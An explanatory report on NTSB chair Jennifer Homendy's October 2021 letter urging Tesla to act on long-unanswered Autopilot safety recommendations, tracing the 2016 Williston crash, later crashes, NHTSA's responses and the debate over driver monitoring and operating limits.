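# Jennifer Homendy's October 2021 letter to Elon Musk on Tesla's unanswered safety recommendations

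## The 2016 Williston crash and what the NTSB asked of Tesla

On 25 October 2021 Jennifer Homendy, chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), wrote to Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla, asking him to act on two safety recommendations that the company had left unanswered for four years. Both concerned Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance suite, and came out of the NTSB's investigation of a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016.

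The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and issues safety recommendations. Recipients are free to decline these recommendations. The agency has no regulatory authority, as Krisher noted in *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021), an Associated Press report on the letter. That authority belongs to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can set safety standards and require a manufacturer to recall vehicles that fail them or that have a safety-related defect, according to its booklet for car owners, *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects And Recalls*. Such a defect is, roughly, a problem that poses an unreasonable risk and may exist across a group of vehicles of the same design. A manufacturer can contest a recall order in federal court, where NHTSA carries the burden of proof.

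Two technical terms, Level 2 automation and operational design domain, recur throughout the dispute. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over. Autopilot is a Level 2 system when its two main parts work together: Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for vehicles ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is intended to work, such as road type, speed range, weather and light.

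### The crash on US-27A

On the afternoon of Saturday 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old from Ohio, was driving a 2015 Tesla Model S east on US-27A from a job in Cedar Key. The fullest account of the crash that followed is the NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, adopted on 12 September 2017. The highway has four lanes and a grassy median at the crash site, but it has intersections and private driveways, so traffic can cross it. The speed limit was 65 mph, and Brown had set the cruise control to 74.

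At 4:36 p.m. an oncoming truck turned left across the eastbound lanes toward a side road. The Model S struck the right side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and passed underneath, and the impact sheared off the car's roof. The car then went through a culvert and two wire fences, broke a utility pole and stopped in a front yard about 910 feet from the first impact. Brown died, and the truck driver was unhurt.

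Neither Brown nor the car had braked. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the sun was high behind the Tesla. The NTSB calculated a line of sight of 1,132 feet from the crest of a slight rise to the west, which at 74 mph gave the two drivers up to 10.4 seconds to see each other and react. In NHTSA's reconstruction, published in *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), Brown had at least seven seconds.

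The two agencies agree on why the car did not react. Its automatic emergency braking acted only if a camera and a radar agreed. The camera's software classified targets by comparing them with a large set of images of the rear ends of vehicles, and the radar looked for objects moving along the road in the same direction as the car. The side of a trailer crossing the road matched neither pattern. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers about this, and none had designed the automatic braking in their cars up to the 2016 model year to stop for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Mercedes did no better than a Tesla in this situation.

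The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the truck driver's failure to yield the right of way, which later retellings tend to omit. It also cites Brown's inattention, which resulted from relying too much on the automation and left him unresponsive to the truck. The NTSB found that Autopilot's "operational design" contributed to that overreliance by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance and warnings. Florida police cited the truck driver. His blood contained THC, the active ingredient of marijuana, but the NTSB could not establish whether it had impaired him, or what Brown was doing instead of watching the road. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and federal law keeps its crash reports out of civil suits for damages.

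### How Autopilot checked the driver and the road

Autopilot judged whether the driver was paying attention by measuring torque, the turning force that a hand applies to the steering wheel. The weight of resting hands was enough to register. When the system felt nothing for long enough, it went through a fixed sequence, which the two agencies describe in much the same way, with NHTSA supplying the intervals:

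1. The instrument panel showed the words "Hold Steering Wheel".
2. After 15 more seconds without torque, a chime sounded.
3. After another 10 seconds, a louder chime followed.
4. If the driver still did not respond within about 5 seconds, the car slowed down in its lane, eventually to a full stop with its hazard lights flashing.

Touching the wheel at any point cancelled the warning sequence and restarted the timer, and on Brown's car a driver could do this any number of times. Above 45 mph, the first visual warning came after 1 to 5 minutes without hands on the wheel, sooner on an open road and later behind another vehicle. At 45 mph or below, it came only if the car was rounding a sufficiently sharp bend.

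Tesla was even less strict about where drivers could use Autopilot. In the owner's manual, it warned them to stay fully attentive and to use Autosteer only on "highways and limited-access roads", which it described elsewhere in the manual as roads with entry and exit ramps. The software enforced none of this, and Autopilot would engage wherever it could detect adequate lane markings. Yet the system did determine the road type and speed limit, using GPS, commercial map data and a camera that read speed signs. It classed State Road 24, the two-lane road on which Brown began his trip, as "non-preferred" and capped his speed there at 5 mph over the limit. It classed US-27A as "preferred" and would have allowed him to go 90 mph. Tesla was therefore already using road type to limit Autopilot's speed, but had chosen not to use it to restrict where Autopilot could engage.

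Data from the car's memory card showed that Brown's last trip took 41 minutes, with Autopilot active for 37 of them. The NTSB found that the system detected his hands on the wheel seven times in those 37 minutes, for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. The longest stretch between alerts without hands on the wheel was nearly 6 minutes. The visual warning appeared seven times and was followed by the first chime six times, but the second chime never sounded. These counts suggest that Brown put a hand on the wheel in response to each warning, mostly after the first chime, and took it off again a few seconds later. His last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact.

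### The two recommendations

The first recommendation to the carmakers, H-17-41, addresses the gap between what the manual advised and what the software allowed. Neither road on Brown's route was a limited-access road, but the system let him use it on both. The NTSB reasoned that a warning in a manual leaves the decision to the driver, and that as long as automation does not restrict itself to suitable conditions, "the risk of driver misuse remains". NHTSA had already published a policy on automated vehicles that used the idea of an operational design domain, but it was voluntary and aimed mainly at Levels 3 to 5. The NTSB thought the idea mattered just as much at Level 2, because Level 2 systems have more limitations than higher-level ones. It asked manufacturers to build in "system safeguards" that would keep drivers from using the automation outside the conditions it was designed for.

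Board member Christopher Hart wrote more bluntly about drivers' behavior in a concurring statement, which the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, joined. Hart wrote that very few owners read the manual and that some of those who do will experiment to see how far the car can go. He thought the name "Autopilot" made matters worse, because airline pilots know they still have work to do when the autopilot is on, but the public may not. He also pointed out that the manual's wording was ambiguous, because US-27A "is arguably a highway".

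In H-17-42, the NTSB asked manufacturers to "develop applications to more effectively sense the driver's level of engagement" and to alert the driver "when engagement is lacking" while the automation is in use. It did not specify a technology or a time limit. Psychologists have known for decades that people are bad at monitoring automation that mostly works, which is what drivers must do with a Level 2 system. Steering torque cannot show whether they are doing it, because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The NTSB therefore called torque "a poor surrogate means" of judging engagement, and concluded that Tesla's way of monitoring the driver and responding was not effective. It pointed to one alternative close to sale, the 2018 Cadillac CT6, which had a small infrared camera on the steering column to track the driver's head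 position.

The NTSB named Infiniti, Mercedes-Benz, BMW, Audi and Volvo models that also used torque. It addressed both recommendations to six manufacturers of Level 2 vehicles: Tesla and the American arms of BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo Cars. The other five replied in the years that followed.

The NTSB could not enforce H-17-41, so in H-17-38 it asked NHTSA, which might be able to, to develop a method of verifying that manufacturers had built such safeguards into their Level 2 vehicles. NHTSA (2018) replied in a letter of 7 February 2018 that it had "no current plans" to do so, which left compliance with H-17-41 voluntary. It said it would rely on its existing power to act if it found a defect trend, and it asked the NTSB to close H-17-38 as acceptably answered.

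### What the recommendations would have changed on this trip

If H-17-41 had been in force, with the limits given in Tesla's manual, Autosteer would not have engaged on State Road 24 or US-27A, and Brown would have steered the whole way himself. In its coverage of the board's September 2017 hearing, Consumer Reports said the board had concluded that GPS-based programming could have locked the system out on this road. The best argument for the recommendation, and a strong one, is that a driver who has to steer can still look away, but at 74 mph he cannot do so for minutes at a time without leaving his lane.

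The effect of H-17-41, however, depends on who defines the conditions for using Autopilot. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. State Road 24 does not fit that description, but US-27A at the crash site does. A lockout on those terms would have blocked most of Brown's Autopilot use that afternoon but still left the system available where he died. Under H-17-41, a manufacturer would restrict the system to the conditions it was designed for, but the recommendation does not define those conditions. Even a strict lockout would not have stopped the truck from turning across the road or enabled the emergency braking to recognize it.

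If Tesla had already implemented H-17-42, a camera could have detected that Brown was not looking ahead, wherever his hands were, and an alert within a few seconds could have given him time to brake. There is some evidence that he would have responded, since he cancelled every warning on the trip by touching the wheel before the second chime. But those touches do not show that he also looked up, and an alert halfway through the available 10 seconds would have left him little time. Much would have depended on how quickly the manufacturer chose to sound the alert, because the recommendation does not specify this.

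### The case that Tesla had already done enough

NHTSA, the regulator, had already investigated the same crash and taken no action by the time the NTSB issued its recommendations. It opened a defect investigation on 28 June 2016, covering 43,781 Model S and Model X cars, and closed it on 19 January 2017. It identified no defect in the design or performance of Autopilot or the automatic braking, and no incident in which they had failed to work as designed. The NTSB agreed that the braking system had not been designed to detect a crossing truck, but the two agencies differed on misuse. NHTSA had ordered Tesla to explain what misuse its engineers had foreseen, and learned that they had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. It concluded that Tesla's measures appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk from such misuse. It added that closing the case was not a finding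 that no defect existed.

According to the same document, the crash rate of Tesla's cars fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer was installed, a figure that Tesla's defenders quoted for years. NHTSA compared the number of airbag-deployment crashes per mile driven before and after installation. A footnote explains that the rates cover all miles, not just those driven on Autopilot, so the comparison cannot show what effect the system had while it was switched on. When the NTSB announced its findings, Tesla responded that "Autopilot significantly increases safety" and cited an earlier government study in support, according to Reuters' *Tesla's Autopilot Played a 'Major Role' in Fatal 2016 Crash* (2017). Brown's family had also defended the car, saying that it had not killed their son and that "zero tolerance for deaths would totally stop innovation and improvements".

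Tesla's better argument was that it had already changed its software. On 23 September 2016, a year before the NTSB made its recommendations, it sent version 8 to the whole fleet.

| | Version 7.1, on Brown's car | Version 8, September 2016 (on "preferred" roads) |
|---|---|---|
| First warning above 45 mph | After 1 to 5 minutes without hands | After 2 minutes on an open road, 3 behind another vehicle |
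| First warning at lower speeds | None, except on sharp bends | After 10 minutes from 8 to 45 mph; none below 8 mph |
| Effect of road type on warnings | None | Changes their timing |
| Penalty for repeated warnings | None | Three warnings disable Autosteer for an hour or until a restart |
| Road types on which Autopilot refuses to engage | None | None |

If Brown had behaved the same way under version 8, his six chimes would probably have triggered the penalty and disabled Autosteer before he reached the truck. The shorter time limit would not have helped him. NHTSA lists use of the cruise-control stalk among the signs of engagement that Tesla's system accepted, so his last change of speed should have restarted the count. A two-minute limit would then have run out about eight seconds after the collision. The NTSB cited a stricter United Nations regulation, due to take effect in early 2018,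 which required a lane-keeping system to warn the driver after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and switch itself off after a minute. Under that rule, Autosteer would have shut down about 50 seconds before the impact.

The update did not satisfy the NTSB. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings, which was the problem H-17-41 was meant to address. The system also still relied on steering-wheel torque. Version 8 prompted drivers more often and penalized slow responses, but a driver who touched the wheel promptly at each prompt could keep looking at something else. Hart was also concerned that Tesla had kept the last step in the sequence, in which the car stops in a travel lane if the driver does not respond, because a stopped car is itself a hazard on a fast road.

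The NTSB sent its recommendations by letter on 28 September 2017, two weeks after Tesla had said publicly that it would evaluate them. It addressed Tesla's letter, which is collected in the NTSB's *New Safety Recommendations*, to Diarmuid O'Connell, the company's vice president of business development. The board asked Tesla to explain what it had done or intended to do within 90 days of the letter, so the response was due by 27 December 2017.

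## Four years without an answer, 2017 to 2021

Tesla had not replied when the 90 days ran out on 27 December 2017. In its guidance for recipients, *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks an organization to explain what it has done or intends to do, with a timeline, and to send an update at least once a year while the recommendation stays open. The organization can also propose a different remedy.

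The NTSB then grades the response. Five of the grades that it defines in its *Status Explanation* matter here:

- **Open—Await Response:** the grade that every recommendation receives automatically when the NTSB issues it.
- **Open—Acceptable Response:** the recipient plans something that would satisfy the recommendation once complete.
- **Open—Unacceptable Response:** the recipient disagrees, or offers an alternative that the board rejects, and the board wants it to think again. The board can also use this grade when it considers progress too slow.
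- **Closed—Reconsidered:** the recipient rejects the recommendation and persuades the board that it is right to do so.
- **Closed—Unacceptable Action/No Response Received:** no reply ever came.

### The other five manufacturers

By August 2019, BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo had replied on H-17-42, according to the NTSB's report on a later Tesla crash, *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019). They described their existing systems, their efforts to reduce misuse and the improvements to driver monitoring they were considering. On H-17-41, Sumwalt told a Senate committee in *Highly Automated Vehicles* (2019) that the same five had reported steps to keep their systems within the intended conditions. Some news reports from early 2020 name only Volkswagen, Nissan and BMW, but at least one, in Claims Journal, gives the three as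 examples.

The NTSB summarized the companies' replies together and gave no dates, so it is harder to establish what each company said and when. Mercedes-Benz had probably answered by 8 March 2018, when the NTSB sent it a letter about driver monitoring, according to Transport Topics' *Driver Engagement Critical Issue for Cars That Steer Themselves*. The NTSB's September 2017 letter to Volvo went to Volvo Group North America, a truck maker separate from Volvo Cars, but the 2019 report lists Volvo Car USA as the recipient.

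The acceptable grade meant that the NTSB had approved a company's plans but had not yet found that the company had done what it asked. All five companies still had that grade in February 2021, more than three years after the letters went out, and the recommendations were still open. Some had started with stricter limits than Tesla. In June 2017, before the NTSB issued the recommendations, Carrier Management (2017) reported that Audi, a Volkswagen brand, had a system that worked only up to 40 mph and required the driver to check in with the steering wheel every 15 seconds.

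Like Tesla, NHTSA missed its 90-day deadline, and its letter of February 2018 came six weeks late. The NTSB graded the agency's refusal of recommendation H-17-38 as unacceptable.

### The break of April 2018

Tesla's reply was already three months overdue when the company had a dispute with the NTSB over a crash investigation. The crash, in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018, killed Walter Huang, an Apple engineer driving a Model X. Tesla was a "party" to the investigation. The NTSB lets companies with relevant technical knowledge join investigations as parties, on condition that they do not release investigative information themselves.

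A week after the crash, Tesla published a blog post saying Huang's hands had been off the wheel for the last six seconds and that he had received several warnings earlier in the drive. Good Morning America reported that the NTSB said Tesla had been "extremely cooperative" with vehicle data but that the agency was "unhappy" about the release. Musk replied that Tesla would always release critical crash data immediately, because doing otherwise would be unsafe.

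According to a letter from Sumwalt to Musk (NTSB, 2018), the two men spoke by phone on 6 April. Sumwalt explained the rules, and Musk said that Tesla wanted to remain a party. Around 10 April, Tesla issued another statement, which Sumwalt considered incomplete and speculative about the cause of the crash. He told Musk on 11 April that the NTSB was revoking Tesla's party status, and confirmed it in writing the next day. Late on 11 April, Tesla announced that it had withdrawn. Korosec (2018), in *Tesla Withdraws From NTSB Fatal Model X Crash Investigation*, described this as an attempt to preempt its removal. Tesla said it withdrew because the party agreement barred it from releasing information about Autopilot, a restriction it believed "fundamentally affects public safety negatively", according to Business Insurance's *NTSB removes Tesla as a party in its probe of Autopilot crash*.

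This quarrel does not seem to have caused Tesla's silence on the recommendations, since the deadline had passed months earlier. Sumwalt did not mention the recommendations in his letter, and he wrote that he looked forward to working with Tesla on two other investigations. Tesla also stayed in contact with the NTSB. That April, an NTSB spokesman said Tesla had reported making some improvements and was working on more, according to Transport Topics. In February 2020 another spokesman, Chris O'Neil, told Claims Journal that Tesla was in regular contact with the NTSB's investigators but had sent no formal correspondence to the officials who track recommendations. "It's not the norm," he said. Tesla declined to comment on the driver-monitoring recommendation in 2018 and did not answer press questions in 2020, so its reason for not writing remains unknown.

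### Culver City, Mountain View and Delray Beach

In these years the NTSB investigated three more crashes in which Autopilot was engaged. The first was in Culver City, California, on 22 January 2018, less than four weeks after the deadline. A Model S was following another vehicle in the carpool lane of Interstate 405, where a fire truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle ahead moved out of the lane 3 to 4 seconds before the crash. The Tesla then recognized nothing ahead of it and sped up from about 21 mph toward its set speed of 80 mph. It hit the truck at 31 mph, half a second after warning the driver, and nobody was hurt.

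Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. In the last 3 minutes 41 seconds before the crash, he did not touch the wheel firmly enough to register. He got no warning in that time because, at speeds between 8 and 25 mph, the software waited 10 minutes before issuing one. In its probable cause, the NTSB cited the driver's failure to respond to the truck, due to inattention and overreliance on Autopilot. It also cited Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving, and his use of the system against Tesla's guidance. The better monitoring recommended in H-17-42 might have helped, but H-17-41 would not have, because Tesla considered a divided highway like this one suitable for Autopilot.

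The same is largely true of the Mountain View crash, which also happened on a freeway. Huang's car steered left out of its lane into the gore, the paved wedge between the main lanes and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. In *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was Autopilot steering into the gore because of its limitations, and Huang's failure to respond. It concluded that he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, likely by a game on his phone, and that Tesla's ineffective driver monitoring contributed to the crash. The NTSB also blamed California agencies for the severity of his injuries, because they had failed to report or promptly repair a crash cushion damaged 11 days earlier. Huang had complained that Autopilot veered toward this spot, and data from the car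 showed it doing so four days before he died.

H-17-41 matters most for the crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The NTSB's list of *Partial Automation Investigations* describes the sequence as one that "closely resembles the Williston crash". The details in its *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* bear this out:

| | Williston, May 2016 | Delray Beach, March 2019 |
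|---|---|---|
| Car and speed | Model S, 74 mph | Model 3, 69 mph |
| Road | Divided highway with cross traffic | Divided highway with cross traffic |
| Truck | Turned left across the car's lanes | Crossed the car's lanes from a private driveway |
| Driver's reaction | None | None |
| Impact | Car passed under the trailer and lost its roof | Car passed under the trailer and lost its roof |
| Deaths | The car's driver | The car's driver |
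| Main cause | Truck driver's failure to yield, and car driver's inattention | Truck driver's failure to yield, and car driver's inattention |
| Contributing causes | Autopilot's design, which let the driver disengage | The same, plus Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of verifying such limits |

The last row shows that the NTSB's position had hardened. After a second driver died in the same way, it listed the lack of limits on where Autopilot could operate among the causes of the crash, and blamed both the regulator and the manufacturer. By then it also had a clearer account of where Tesla meant Autopilot to be used. Sumwalt told the Senate that Tesla had described it as designed for highways with a center divider and no cross traffic, a description that fit neither of the roads where the drivers died.

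### The board meeting of February 2020 and NHTSA's reply

The NTSB's board met on 25 February 2020 to consider the Mountain View crash. "Sadly, one manufacturer has ignored us, and that manufacturer is Tesla," Sumwalt said, according to Engadget's *NTSB chair eviscerates Tesla for inaction over Autopilot concerns*. He said the board had heard nothing in the 881 days since the recommendations went out. Tesla had not formally replied, but during the Mountain View investigation it had told investigators that it did not think limits on operating conditions applied to a Level 2 system.

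Robert Molloy, the NTSB's director of highway safety, called NHTSA's hands-off approach "misguided" and said that nothing was more disappointing than seeing Tesla and NHTSA ignore recommendations, KQED reported. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, responded to Tesla's description of Autopilot as a "beta", or unfinished, product. He said that if the system had known bugs, it was foreseeable that somebody would have a problem with it, and Tesla would then answer that it had warned them.

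The board repeated H-17-41 and H-17-42 in its final report but made no new recommendations to Tesla. In H-20-2, it asked NHTSA, which could compel the company, to evaluate whether Autopilot's limitations, foreseeable misuse and operation outside the intended conditions posed an unreasonable risk, and to make Tesla correct any defect. In two further recommendations, it asked NHTSA to develop performance standards for driver monitoring with SAE International and then to require systems that met them.

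NHTSA (2020) replied on 22 June that it had "not determined that a defect investigation of Autopilot is warranted", and it asked the NTSB to close H-20-2 as reconsidered. On driver monitoring, it promised more research and cooperation with SAE. It discussed H-17-38, the older request for a way to verify manufacturers' safeguards, at much greater length than in 2018, and now called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical".

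NHTSA concluded that no single method could cover every system and every condition. Federal safety standards must be objective and practicable, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. But a system's intended conditions include speed, weather, light and traffic as well as road type, and they differ between manufacturers and can change overnight with a software update. Some safeguards would even make others harder to test, because a system that works only on mapped public roads cannot be tested safely on a closed track.

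This is a good argument against a universal test, but a weaker one against checking only the road type. The NTSB (2021) pointed out in a letter of 1 February 2021 that Level 2 systems could already identify the road they were on and judge whether it was suitable. It also quoted NHTSA's own 2016 enforcement guidance, under which a system that fails to allow for a foreseeably distracted driver may be an unreasonable risk. The guidance called for action before serious injuries occurred, but the NTSB thought NHTSA was waiting for them to occur. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, 14 months after saying that none was warranted.

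### What Tesla changed without replying

Failing to answer a letter is different from failing to act on it, and Tesla did change how Autopilot supervised drivers. The changes known from these years all bear on H-17-42:

- **Between January 2018 and August 2019:** Tesla cut the wait for a hands-off warning below 25 mph from 10 minutes to 2. The NTSB noted the new interval in a footnote to its Culver City report.
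- **After the Culver City crash:** Tesla said that it had updated Autopilot in part to issue more frequent warnings to inattentive drivers, without giving a precise date.
- **Late May 2021:** Tesla began using the cabin camera in some Model 3 and Model Y cars to detect inattentive drivers while Autopilot was on. The Model 3 had carried this camera, above the rearview mirror, since its launch in 2017.

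The shorter intervals fixed a weakness. Under the 2-minute rule, the driver in Culver City would probably have received a warning more than a minute before the crash. But he could have cancelled it by touching the wheel, and the fire truck came into view only in the last few seconds. The camera was the first change that relied on more than steering torque, and it came more than three and a half years after the recommendation.

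Tesla did nothing comparable on H-17-41. Sumwalt testified in November 2019 that Autopilot would still work on any road with adequate lane markings. In late 2020 Tesla moved further from the recommendation by releasing a beta version of Full Self-Driving, its more capable driver-assistance software, which also works on city streets. The NTSB objected that Tesla was testing it on public roads with little oversight.

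### Whether the NTSB was too hard on Tesla

Tesla argued in its defense that Autopilot made driving safer. After the Culver City report, it told Fortune (2019) that owners had driven billions of miles with the system, that its quarterly data showed they were safer than drivers without assistance, and that Autopilot locked out drivers who ignored its warnings. The comparison is weak evidence because Tesla told owners to use Autosteer on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets with or without Autopilot. Tesla had introduced the lockout in 2016, and it still had the same loophole. Musk also objected to one remedy on technical grounds. In a May 2018 tweet, reproduced in The Drive's *NTSB Blames Smartphone Use, Tesla's 'Completely Inadequate' Tech*, he wrote that Tesla had rejected eye tracking "for being ineffective, not for cost". General Motors was already using a camera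 to monitor drivers' heads and eyes, and Tesla used one itself three years later, which makes his objection harder to sustain.

Some observers thought the agency had overreached. One reader commented on Brad Templeton's blog post *NTSB comes down hard on Tesla, Driver Monitoring, AEB* (2020) that the finding on Mountain View "goes way too far" and that lawsuits should settle such matters. Another complained that the NTSB had taken two years to report, while Tesla had updated Autopilot at least ten times, and said the system was useful on smaller roads because it kept the car centered. Templeton defended the agency's record but thought it wasted effort on side issues. The point about smaller roads is the most serious objection, because a lockout under H-17-41 would remove any benefit Autopilot brings there, which the NTSB had not measured.

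Tesla also arguably got more than its share of scrutiny. All four partial-automation crashes that the NTSB investigated between 2016 and 2019 involved Teslas, although by early 2020 NHTSA's crash investigators had opened 11 inquiries involving other manufacturers' systems, compared with 14 for Tesla. The NTSB acknowledges in its *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* that no standard for driver monitoring existed, so Tesla had not broken one.

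The NTSB had narrower grounds than its critics suggested. Three people had died in crashes where it found the same overreliance on Autopilot and weak monitoring of drivers' attention. Two of them died on roads with cross traffic. The NTSB had let manufacturers choose the technology, and it had a procedure for withdrawing a recommendation if the recipient showed that the recommendation would not work. NHTSA used that procedure in June 2020 to argue its case at length. Tesla could have used it to present its crash data and its doubts about eye tracking. By February 2021 the NTSB had changed Tesla's grade on both recommendations from "Await Response" to "Unacceptable Response".

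## The letter of 25 October 2021 and its argument

Homendy wrote to Musk 1,488 days after the NTSB sent Tesla the two recommendations and 1,398 days after Tesla's reply was due. She had recently become chair, and she and Musk were already disagreeing publicly about Full Self-Driving (FSD).

### Homendy, Musk and the wider release of FSD

At the start of September 2021, Musk planned to open the FSD beta to many more owners within the month, as Hetzner (2021) reported in *Musk aims to roll out full self-driving to Tesla owners this month*. Tesla was charging $10,000 for the FSD package, and most buyers still could not use the beta, according to Loveday (2021) in *NTSB Chief Says Tesla Should Focus On 'Basic Safety Issues'*.

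Homendy told the Wall Street Journal that "basic safety issues have to be addressed" before Tesla expanded to city streets, according to Bloomberg's *U.S. Investigator Urges Tesla to Fix Self-Driving Concerns*. She called the name "Full Self-Driving" "misleading and irresponsible". According to Green Car Reports, she argued that buyers pay more attention to marketing than to the warnings in a manual or on a carmaker's website. Hart had made much the same complaint about the name "Autopilot" in 2017. CleanTechnica's *NTSB Chair Seems Overly Concerned About Tesla Terminology While Ignoring Warnings* (2021) objected that she had overlooked the warnings and reminders that Tesla already gave drivers.

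Musk responded publicly on 25 September by tweeting a link to Homendy's Wikipedia page, without addressing her point about safety. Saleem reports in *Tesla (TSLA) Trolls Attack the Wikipedia Page of the NTSB Director* that Musk's supporters then attacked the page and that Wikipedia restricted who could edit it.

Tesla still let owners request access to the beta. On Sunday 24 October it withdrew the newest version, 10.3, less than a day after releasing it, because users had complained of false collision warnings and other faults. The next day, according to InsideEVs, Musk said that a power-saving mode had interfered with FSD. Homendy sent her letter the same day.

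### What Homendy wrote

David Zipper, a transport journalist and visiting fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, obtained the letter and tweeted about it that day, according to Jalopnik's *Are The Feds Actually Thinking About Regulating Tesla?* (2021). The Associated Press, Reuters, Agence France-Presse (AFP) and Jalopnik each quoted or summarized different passages. Together, their reports preserve most of the argument, but not the full wording or the exact order of every point.

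Homendy opened by citing the recommendations by date and number, along with the investigation behind them. She reminded Musk that the driver at Williston had used Autopilot on roads where Tesla had not designed it to operate safely, and that the system had not monitored him effectively. The other five manufacturers had told the NTSB what they would do, but Tesla, she wrote, was "the only manufacturer that did not officially respond" (quoted in an AFP report in IndustryWeek, 2021).

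She then turned to the later crashes. According to Jalopnik, she pointed out that a nearly identical crash, which must be the one in Delray Beach, had happened while Tesla stayed silent. AFP instead reported that she described a fatal 2018 crash in California, on a road not meant for the system. That does not fit Mountain View, where the car was on a freeway, so AFP may have mixed up details of the two crashes. Homendy concluded from the investigations that "the potential for misuse requires a system design change", and the rest of her case depends on this conclusion. She was asking Tesla to change the car, and clearer instructions to drivers would not have been enough.

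*Tesla keeps ignoring the government's requests to fix Autopilot* (Hawkins, 2021) reports that Homendy also quoted Musk's statement that safety "is always the primary design requirement for a Tesla". She argued that the FSD release undercut this statement because Tesla was letting customers test the software on public roads "without first addressing the very design shortcomings" that had allowed three fatal crashes.

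The fullest version of the AP report, Transport Topics' *NTSB Wants Tesla to Limit Where Autopilot Can Operate*, records that Homendy also thanked Tesla for cooperating with two investigations then under way into fatal crashes in Spring, Texas, and Coral Gables, Florida. She added that the NTSB had long supported technology that prevents crashes, if companies introduced it with "the safety of all road users foremost in mind". But she was "deeply concerned" about Tesla's inaction. She invited Musk to "complete action" on the recommendations if he was "serious about putting safety front and center".

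### Who decides where a Level 2 system may operate

Homendy also rejected the reason Tesla had given for leaving Autopilot available on almost any road. According to the NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), Tesla had told the agency that "ODD [operational design domain] limits are not applicable for Level 2 driver assist systems" because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

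There is a reasonable case for this position. At Level 2 the driver remains responsible for the car, much as with ordinary cruise control, which carmakers do not confine to highways. The driver can also see things that a map does not show, such as fog or a lane closed that morning. A simple lockout by road type would block Autopilot on an empty divided road with one farm track crossing it, but allow it on a freeway in heavy rain.

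Some of the NTSB's own findings also suggest that driver attention matters. The NTSB wrote of the Delray Beach crash that an attentive driver "would have seen the truck in time" to avoid it. The right kind of road does not protect people from an inattentive driver. Huang died on a freeway. In 2024 three people died on interstates in Texas and Pennsylvania when Ford cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford's system monitored drivers with a camera, but a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer.

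Homendy answered Tesla by citing the crash record. As Jalopnik summarized it, the NTSB had concluded in several investigations that the lack of limits on Autopilot contributed to the crash. The board named that failure among the causes only in the Delray Beach crash. In the Williston crash, it blamed a design that let the driver use Autopilot in ways that went against Tesla's guidance, which is nearly the same finding.

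The two Florida deaths show that some drivers will use Autopilot on roads where Tesla advises against it and can die doing so. But a handful of crash investigations cannot establish that a lockout would save lives overall, because they do not measure how often drivers used Autopilot safely on such roads or how those drivers would have fared without it.

The timing of the Delray Beach crash makes a more specific case for a lockout. The car detected no torque on the steering wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, while it traveled about 780 feet, and Autopilot gave no warning. Even the stricter United Nations rule allowed 15 seconds before a warning. No plausible shortening of the torque timer would have helped this driver, but a quick camera-based alert might have, as might a lockout that kept Autopilot from engaging on that road and left him to steer.

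Tesla's position on the definition was weak. SAE's standard J3016, which defines Level 2, treats the operational design domain of a Level 2 system as limited, as the NTSB pointed out to NHTSA. Tesla itself had described the kind of highway it designed Autopilot for. But J3016 only classifies systems, and a manufacturer can accept that its system has limits without accepting a duty to enforce them in software. The NTSB's case for enforcement therefore has to rest on how drivers behave.

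Tesla's argument also depends on drivers knowing that the choice is theirs. In a 2024 letter to Tesla about FSD crashes in poor visibility, NHTSA suggested that the drivers might not have known this. If the driver's judgment is the only safeguard, the manufacturer has good reason to ensure that the driver is paying attention. For most of the four years before Homendy's letter, Tesla let drivers choose roads almost freely but used a monitor that a hand on the wheel could satisfy. NHTSA later concluded that this mismatch had produced a "critical safety gap". Tesla's position is therefore a fair reason to prioritize monitoring drivers' attention over restricting where they can use the system, and it makes H-17-42 more pressing.

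### Silence, inaction and the later crashes

Homendy complained that Tesla had neither replied to the safety recommendations nor acted on them. The missing reply was easy to prove, and it was embarrassing because five competitors had replied. She ended by asking for action, so a polite reply alone would not have been enough.

The charge of inaction was accurate for H-17-41, since Tesla had done nothing to restrict where Autopilot would engage, but it was too sweeping for H-17-42. Tesla had shortened some of its warning intervals and, five months before the letter, had begun using the cabin camera in some cars. Hawkins reported that the alerts had become more frequent, but the AP, Reuters and AFP reports did not mention this.

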